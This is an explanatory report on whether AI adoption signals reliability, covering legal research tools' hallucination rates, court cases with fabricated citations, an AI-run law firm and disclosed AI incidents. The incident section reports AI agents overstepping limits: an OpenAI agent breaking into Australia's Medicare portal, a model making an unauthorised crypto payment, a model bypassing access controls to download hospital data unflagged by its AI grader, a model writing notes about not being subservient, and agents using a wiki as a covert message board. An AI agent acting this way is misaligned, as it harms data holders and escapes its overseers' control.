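Legal research tools generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a database of cases and statutes, then passes the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Vendors presented this as a cure for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its assistant "does not make up facts".

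*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in a law journal in 2025) tested such claims with 202 questions. The team registered the questions in advance so that it couldn't select ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, such as those in bar exams, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise that a good answer would correct. The team ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

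| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a full answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to make a mistake. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

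Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. LexisNexis's promise covered only the linked citations, so an answer could misstate the law without breaking the promise, as long as the link led to a real case.

Firms couldn't have relied on this study when they first bought the tools. At least 41 of the 100 largest US firms had begun to use some form of AI by January 2024, according to a count that Magesh and colleagues cite. Thomson Reuters was already selling the Westlaw tool to firms when it turned down the researchers' three requests for access. It let them test the tool only after they released their first results. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, later compared vendors' old and new marketing and found that most had overclaimed and then backtracked, at least implicitly,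 according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

### Newer tests

Vendors have replaced the models behind these products since 2024, and newer tests have had mixed results. The most favourable is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which put 200 research questions from US law firms to ChatGPT and three legal products in July 2025. Lawyers answered the same questions without using generative AI. Graders scored each answer for accuracy, sources and presentation without knowing who had written it. The AI products averaged 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers gave shorter answers, so they may have lost points for missing details.

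Neither Westlaw nor Lexis appears in those results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published average will be higher than the average for the tools on sale.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders' tools for comparing the laws of all 50 states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with an answer key compiled by US Labor Department lawyers. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, whereas answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. Half of Westlaw's yes answers were wrong, meaning it reported provisions that did not exist, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions that did. Lexis+ AI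 was also inconsistent. When the team asked 24 questions about a few states at a time instead of all 50, half its answers changed.

The answer key also had mistakes. A research tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped build, found 135 provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The team didn't fully correct the commercial tools' scores, so the true figures may be somewhat higher than 58% and 64%. But of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw that the team checked, only five were right.

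The two studies' results differ partly because they used different types of questions. Even within the Vals test, scores were 14 points lower on questions involving the laws of more than one jurisdiction. A firm that tried a tool on everyday questions could easily overestimate how well the tool would handle a 50-state survey.

Long answers also give a system more chances to make a mistake. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or didn't support. The system with the fewest bad claims on data protection law, which used GPT-5, got only 1.5% of its claims wrong. But it made about 18 claims per answer, so 20% of its answers contained a mistake, which is the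 rate that matters to a lawyer who wants to rely on the whole answer.

Models also tend to cite something when the right authority is missing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave six language models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings, or legal conclusions, each passage was citing. In 1,670 items the correct holding was absent, so the right answer was "none", but the models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of them. Most were small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Accepting an answer only when a second, specialised model agreed halved the best tested model's wrong citations.

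None of these studies tested the versions of Westlaw and Lexis that firms were using by the end of 2026. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' own evaluation, in which experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel product on 50 complex tasks. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 50 tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

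### The database of fabricated citations

Charlotin also keeps the main public record of AI mistakes that reach court, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total was 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

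Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it had 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Only 117 of the lawyers' entries include the name of the AI tool. About half of those list ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers.

Courts' responses range from a warning to suspension. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.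 Among entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

The number of US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and 361 more followed by mid-October 2026. This doesn't show that the tools got worse. The number of recorded cases is roughly

filings made with AI × share with a fabricated citation × share that the lawyer misses × share that a court notices and writes about

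Suppose lawyers use AI for a million filings in one year. The AI invents a citation in 2% of them, lawyers miss the error in 5% of those, and courts write about one in five of the filings with missed errors. That produces 200 cases. The next year, lawyers use AI for three million filings, with a better tool that invents citations in only 1%. If nothing else changes, there will be 300 cases, 50% more than the year before, even though the tool's error rate has halved.

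Nobody knows any of the four real numbers. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the database is tiny compared with all US litigation, and that courts may miss some fabrications. Growth in AI use could explain much of the increase in entries. At the pace up to October, US entries involving lawyers would reach about 465 in 2026, 2.2 times the 2025 figure. The share of legal professionals using AI more than doubled in the year to autumn 2025, though the comparison is crude because the survey counted people, not filings.

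A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 about halfway through the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models for the decline, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall. He may be right, but he finds many decisions late. The database held 719 cases around January 2026. By November it held about 944 from before 2026 (2,334 minus the 1,390 from 2026), so he seems to have added around 200 older decisions. Similar late additions could erase much of the recent decline. The count may also be falling because judges write less about fabricated citations as these become familiar.

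In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir examined in the database, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen Westlaw's and Lexis's AI make this kind of error, and others found such errors harder to detect than fake cases. If tools now invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, courts may notice a smaller share of the mistakes.

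### Why firms can use unreliable tools

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it cites, whichever tool produced it. Guidance from the American Bar Association lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but courts don't excuse fake citations because most of the others are accurate. In a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, the lawyer pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fabrications, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. California's bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed a similar rule.

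This duty makes a tool's reliability less important to the firm that buys it. Suppose researching a question by hand takes a lawyer five hours. An AI tool produces ten authorities within minutes, and reading the relevant part of each takes ten minutes. If three of the ten don't support the argument and each takes 20 minutes to replace, the lawyer finishes in two hours and 40 minutes. Even with a perfect tool, the lawyer would have to read all ten, which would take an hour and 40 minutes. The unreliable tool saves more than two hours over research by hand, so the firm has good reason to buy it.

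Invented cases attract the most attention, but they are the easiest errors to catch. A lawyer can find out within seconds whether a case exists, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project for checking AI's work against court records. Finding out whether the case supports the argument requires reading it. Omissions are harder still to catch, because a lawyer can check every citation and never learn about a missing case that would have defeated the argument. The low recall of Lexis+ AI in the 50-state test is therefore a more serious problem for careful firms than an invented case would be.

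Wide use in law is thus mainly evidence that the tools save time and that checking their output takes little effort. Many firms were already using AI when a leading product hallucinated in a third of its answers, and they would presumably use it if the rate were now 3%, so their adoption does little to show whether the rate has fallen. Growth in use may still reflect some improvement, because lawyers who keep finding bad citations will eventually stop using a tool. Better evidence would come from a firm that stopped reading the authorities its tool cites, but the duty to check gives firms a strong reason to keep reading them.

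### Garfield AI

One firm in England offers legal services with less involvement from lawyers. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law. Garfield's software helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It acts only for claimants, charges £2 per letter, and can draft claim forms, settlement letters and replies to documents, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025).

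The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law* reports that the approval took eight months of review and that, because of the risk of hallucination, Garfield's system does not propose case law. This restriction removes the task behind most entries in Charlotin's database. The client must also approve each step before the system takes it. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* reports that named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's standards.

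This is technically assisted use because a person approves the output, but that person is the client. A freelancer chasing an invoice can check the amount and the dates but may not notice a legal mistake in the claim form. The solicitors are accountable for the output, but that doesn't show how many documents they read. The £2 price of a letter covers 36 seconds of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour, so Garfield could hardly afford to have one study every letter. Like Doctronic in Utah, Garfield has a financial reason to reduce review, however reliable its system is.

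The stakes are also limited, because a claim can't exceed £10,000 and a debtor who disagrees can dispute it. Some errors will still go unnoticed, since a debtor asked for slightly too much may simply pay. That loss falls on the debtor, not Garfield or its client, so it gives the firm little reason to make the system more accurate.

The first reported court victory for an AI law firm came in June 2026. Garfield's client, a freelancer who had done HR work for a hospitality business, won £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court (Law Society of Ireland, *First litigation win for AI law firm*, 2026). She had used Garfield to write the pre-claim letters and to prepare and issue the proceedings. Garfield then instructed a barrister to represent her (The Lawyer Portal, 2026). The papers were good enough for a valid claim to succeed, but the win doesn't show how often Garfield makes mistakes, because the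 client may have had a strong case and the barrister may have corrected weaknesses at the hearing.

Garfield was considering small claims over housing disrepair as its next area when the SRA approved it, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Those claims require more judgement than claims for unpaid invoices. The SRA could make any such expansion much more informative by publishing how many claims Garfield has issued, how many the courts rejected for errors, and how often solicitors corrected a draft before it went out.

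## Does adoption lead, and how should a forecaster use it?

The figures that the SRA could publish about Garfield are also missing for hospitals, banks and insurers. Outsiders don't know how often these organisations' agents make uncaught errors when working alone. A forecaster needs that rate to test whether adoption predicts reliability.

### How to test a leading indicator

The tester first defines the outcome, which for agents should be uncaught errors per task in autonomous use, with a threshold for a particular job, such as one error in 500 supplier payments. The tester then chooses a signal, such as two banks ending their review of the agent's payments, and a time limit, such as 12 months. The signal is a hit if the error rate is below the threshold within that time, and a false alarm if the rate stays too high. A miss is a job at which agents became reliable without an earlier signal.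 The lead time is the gap between the signal and the date when the error rate reached the threshold.

Suppose a tester follows 40 jobs for several years. Agents become reliable at ten of them, and the signal appears first in six of those ten. It also appears in three of the 30 jobs at which agents stay unreliable. The hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. With only 40 jobs, though, the 95% confidence intervals run from 26% to 88% for the hit rate and from 2% to 27% for the false alarm rate. At the extremes of these intervals, the ratio could be as low as about 1, which would make the signal worthless, or as high as about 40.

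Adoption data also has to make forecasts more accurate than benchmark scores alone would. The tester would check this by making two forecasts for each job from benchmark scores, one with adoption data and one without, and comparing the accuracy of the two sets.

Lead time is hard to measure for agents. An agent has no error rate in autonomous use until a firm lets it work alone, so the first firm to end human review always acts before the outcome data exist. That lead isn't evidence of foresight. Two ways around this are to run the agent in shadow mode, where it processes real cases but its output has no effect, and to test whether the first firms' decisions predict error rates at firms that adopt later.

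By a looser test of timing, adoption of earlier tools did lead public measurement. Mammography software, both of Epic's sepsis models and AI scribes were all in use before the best independent studies of them appeared. But for two of these four tools, adoption was a false signal of reliability.

### Incident reports as outcome data

Like the insurers' loss records, public incident reports count some failures but almost none of the tasks.

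OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed reports. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (OpenAI, September 2026) explains how the company will disclose unexpected or concerning behavior by its models, and it came with six reports. The total had reached 19 by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

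The best-documented delay concerns Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates below, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The last date is that of a news report, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

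| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The public knows | By 24 September | 97 |

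A forecaster who counted public incidents in July would have missed this one. Such disclosure delays make the latest months look safer than they were, as they do in the database of fabricated citations.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach in internal training and evaluation, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. No customer had chosen to deploy it, so the breach isn't evidence that any hospital or insurer misjudged an agent, and it doesn't count as a case where adoption wrongly indicated reliability.

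The number of tasks is an even bigger problem. The review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions" of runs. An incident rate based on these figures would be meaningless, even though nineteen incidents in one billion runs would be a superb record of one in about 53 million. A single report can cover many events. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one report in which a model had left itself notes about not being subservient 27 times. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can keep other incidents private. Outsiders reported one incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, before the company did.

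Other developers' reports aren't comparable. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes OpenAI's admission that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour across training, evaluation and deployment. If one company searches its logs more thoroughly than another, it will find more incidents and look less safe.

Databases built from news coverage have the same gaps, and a count of their entries mainly measures what journalists wrote about. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists breaches at two companies, but the explanation of its label states that no direct harm has occurred yet.

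Incident reports are more useful for showing how agents fail. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model in testing found a cryptocurrency wallet it hadn't been given and made an unauthorised payment from it. A bank could test its own agent for this behaviour. In another case, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, and the AI system grading its work didn't consistently mark this as wrong. The grader's inconsistency is a warning to any firm that plans to replace its human reviewers with another AI model.

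Supervisors could supply proper outcome data by requiring firms to report how many tasks their agents completed without review, how many errors were found in a random sample, and what those errors cost. Until they do, a forecaster has to rely on indirect sources.

### How quickly each source reacts

| Source | What has to happen first | Delay before outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A developer releases a model | Sometimes under a month |
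| Survey | Firms adopt agents and answer questions | Weeks for short official surveys, months for detailed ones |
| Contract | A buyer chooses a supplier and signs | Weeks to three months for US federal spending records, longer for the terms |
| Insurance terms | An insurer drafts a form and files it | Often before the policy goes on sale, but claims can take years |
| Incident report | Somebody notices the failure | About three months for the Medicare portal |

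The earliest evidence is less informative than some that arrives later. Insurers' exclusions for generative AI came early but revealed little about error rates. A contract renewal is better evidence of reliability, but it usually comes a year or more after the first purchase, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model.

Even when adoption is too slow to show the latest improvement in reliability, it can give a forecaster a rough minimum for current reliability. If a bank ends an effective review of some payments in 2027 because of a 2026 model's good record, the best models on sale by then are probably at least as reliable on those payments, apart from any new kinds of failure.

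### Why is adoption slow?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety limits adoption in high-stakes work. Developers improve a product by letting people use it, watching it fail and fixing it. If failures can kill someone, developers can expand use only a little at a time. Self-driving cars went through this cycle for more than two decades, while the chess program AlphaZero could learn in hours from millions of harmless games against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, which the two attribute largely to the difficulty of testing complex models for every situation. They expect this slow pace to continue.

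On this account, slow adoption is partly a sign that agents aren't reliable enough yet. But the follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, weakens that inference. It describes capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world impact, and predicts that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. If these barriers would hold back even a perfect agent, a hospital's refusal to use an agent is weak evidence that the agent is unreliable.

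*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, presses this point. It accepts that institutions may be slow but argues that their slowness is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. The reply and the essay also disagree about how slow adoption has been. The essay reports that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and suggests that personal computers may have spread faster. The reply argues that smartphones, search and social media are better comparisons, and that a survey of adults leaves out companies' direct use of the models.

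Each explanation fits some of the earlier cases. Clinics rarely used retinal screening even though it had done well in a large trial, which supports the critic. In the Princeton tests, agents released up to May 2026 were still inconsistent, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though Kapoor also worked on those tests. The critic's argument goes too far if it covers every decision to adopt. When a bank counts an agent's mistakes, pays for them and then lets the agent work alone, its decision is evidence about the agent as well as the bank.

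Both views predict slow adoption, so the number of adopters can't show which is right. The table shows what each view implies about error rates in the four sectors. Neither side has published predictions this detailed.

| Sector | If unreliability is the main brake | If institutions are the main brake |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Audits of unreviewed prescription renewals find serious errors | The audits go well, but most states still don't allow such renewals |
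| Banking | Validators reject payment agents because tests reveal mistakes | Agents pass the tests, but banks wait for clearer rules |
| Insurance | Insurers collect loss data and keep the exclusions | Loss data look good, and insurers are slow to restore cover |
| Law | Lawyers who check AI research keep finding bad citations | They find almost none, but the rules still make them check |

It would count strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor's view if many independent hospitals and banks ended effective reviews of agents' high-stakes work within a year or two and audits found few errors. An impressive new model wouldn't be enough, since they write that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their position. The critic's view of institutions would be less plausible if a state or supervisor removed the legal barriers and agents then made too many mistakes to keep working alone.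 Utah's prescription pilot could test this if Doctronic's agent reaches the later phases.

### A forecast that needs no hospital

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very capable AI soon, mainly because of what is happening inside AI companies. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

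Their most important evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks investigating progress at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account, METR combined many tests into one score, and most of the tests had clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this score before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave 1.1 to 2.9.

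METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

Progress of this kind doesn't depend on adoption in regulated industries. An AI company can build an agent, use it for its own research and build the next one from the results. Many research mistakes waste only computing time, and the company needs no medical licence or insurance cover for this work. If the forecast is right, hospitals and banks could still be reviewing every output when AI capable of doing their work arrives, and anyone watching only those sectors would have no warning.

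The forecasters use adoption as evidence, but in software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates earlier partly because coding agents had become popular and were bringing in more revenue. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on revenue. Even the superhuman researcher is partly an adoption threshold, since its definition depends on which workers a company would choose. But programmers can run automatic tests on an agent's code before using it, so their adoption of agents may be weak evidence about work in which mistakes are harder to detect.

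The dates warrant caution. METR's public report omits the key evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted early progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. And faster gains on checkable tests don't guarantee that an agent will make fewer than one error in 500 payments.

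This view allows for a long period of little visible change in the four sectors, followed by agents that could do nearly all the office work, so slow adoption in 2027 would not count against it. The view would be less plausible if AI companies still needed their human researchers at the end of 2027, or if the best agents of 2028 kept failing when banks and law firms ran them in shadow mode on ordinary cases.

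### Ranking the signals

A signal is stronger evidence of reliability if the organisation has seen more of the agent's mistakes and would lose more by being wrong. The likelihood ratios below show roughly how much the signals might differ in strength. They are judgements rather than estimates from data, and each assumes that the forecaster knows of only that signal.

| Signal | Illustrative ratio | Reason for its place |
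|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1.05 | It costs little and can come before any test |
| Pilot | 1.1 | The firm is still finding out |
| Paid production use | 1.3 | The firm has committed money, but reviewers may catch the errors |
| Renewal | 1.5 | The firm has seen the agent at work |
| Wider scope | 2 | The firm has seen the agent at work and gives it more to do |
| Reduced review | 4 | More of the agent's errors would reach customers |
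| Liability accepted | 5 | Whoever accepts it pays for the errors |
| Independent outcome data | 15 | Somebody has measured the error rate |
| Withdrawal | 0.25 | The firm has changed its mind after seeing results |

An announcement is very weak evidence of reliability because a firm gains publicity from it whether or not the agent works. A pilot shows that the firm thinks the agent is worth testing, which is a low standard. Paid use is only slightly stronger evidence when people check the output, as the popularity of AI research tools among lawyers shows.

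Renewal of a standalone agent is stronger evidence of reliability than a first purchase because the buyer now has its own experience with the agent. Expanding the agent's scope is stronger evidence still, since a firm can renew a contract out of habit but has to make a fresh decision to give an agent new work. The new work has to be riskier, however, because moving an agent from one clinic to eight similar ones mostly shows that it saves time.

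Reduced review is the largest step in the table among a firm's own decisions, because the employee who caught the agent's errors is gone. Its ratio should be nearer 10 if the review was effective and the firm bears the whole loss, and close to 1 if reviewers were approving everything unread. A supplier's acceptance of liability ranks slightly higher, because the supplier sees results from many customers and has to pay when the agent is wrong. The order reverses if the supplier is a start-up that couldn't pay a large claim.

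Independent outcome data are much stronger evidence of reliability than adoption is. Suppose an auditor checks 1,500 random payments that nobody reviewed and finds no errors. An agent that makes one error in 5,000 payments would pass this audit 74% of the time, while one that makes one in 500 would pass only 5% of the time. The more reliable agent is therefore about 15 times as likely to pass, and calculating that ratio doesn't require guessing the bank's motives.

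Withdrawal is about as strong evidence against reliability as reduced review is for it, so each shifts the odds by a factor of four, in opposite directions. A forecaster should still ask why the firm withdrew, since a new law or a dispute over jobs can end a deployment that was working well.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a new agent for supplier payments, working alone, will make fewer than one uncaught error per 500 payments over the next year. Few earlier agents met this standard, so the forecaster starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25.

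The agent then passes a demanding benchmark that repeats each payment task many times. The forecaster thinks a reliable agent would pass with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds that the agent is reliable to 0.75, or a probability of 43%.

Only two banks use the agent for payments, and both have now stopped reviewing its work. The table of signals gives reduced review a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 for each bank would raise them to 12, a probability of 92%, but would count some of the evidence twice.

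Both banks had seen the benchmark result before they decided, so the 43% already accounts for part of their confidence. For an agent that passes the benchmark, the forecaster thinks the probability that a bank would stop reviewing it is 0.12 if the agent is reliable and 0.04 if it is unreliable. That lowers the likelihood ratio for a single bank from 4 to 3.

The banks also relied on the same supplier's validation report. The forecaster puts the correlation between their decisions at 0.6, so the formula for effective sample size gives 2/(1 + 0.6), or 1.25 independent decisions. The second bank therefore adds a quarter of an independent decision, so its ratio is 3^0.25, or about 1.32.

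| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The agent passes the benchmark | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The first bank ends review | 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| The second bank ends review | 1.32 | 2.96 | 75% |

The final figure is 75%, compared with 92% when the overlap is ignored. It depends more on the starting estimate than on the correlation. It would be 87% if the banks were independent and 69% if they were perfectly correlated, but 57% if the forecaster had started at 10%. If four other banks had used the agent but kept their reviews, each would multiply the odds by 0.88/0.96, which would lower the result to about 68% if they were treated as independent.

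Somebody has to audit the payments at the end of the year to find out whether the two banks' decisions improved the forecast. Each forecast can then be penalized by its Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result. If the agent meets the standard, the penalty is 0.06 for the 75% forecast and 0.33 for the 43% forecast based on the benchmark alone. If it fails, the penalties are 0.56 and 0.18. One result could easily be luck, so the forecaster would need dozens of audited jobs to learn whether including adoption in the forecast lowers the average penalty.
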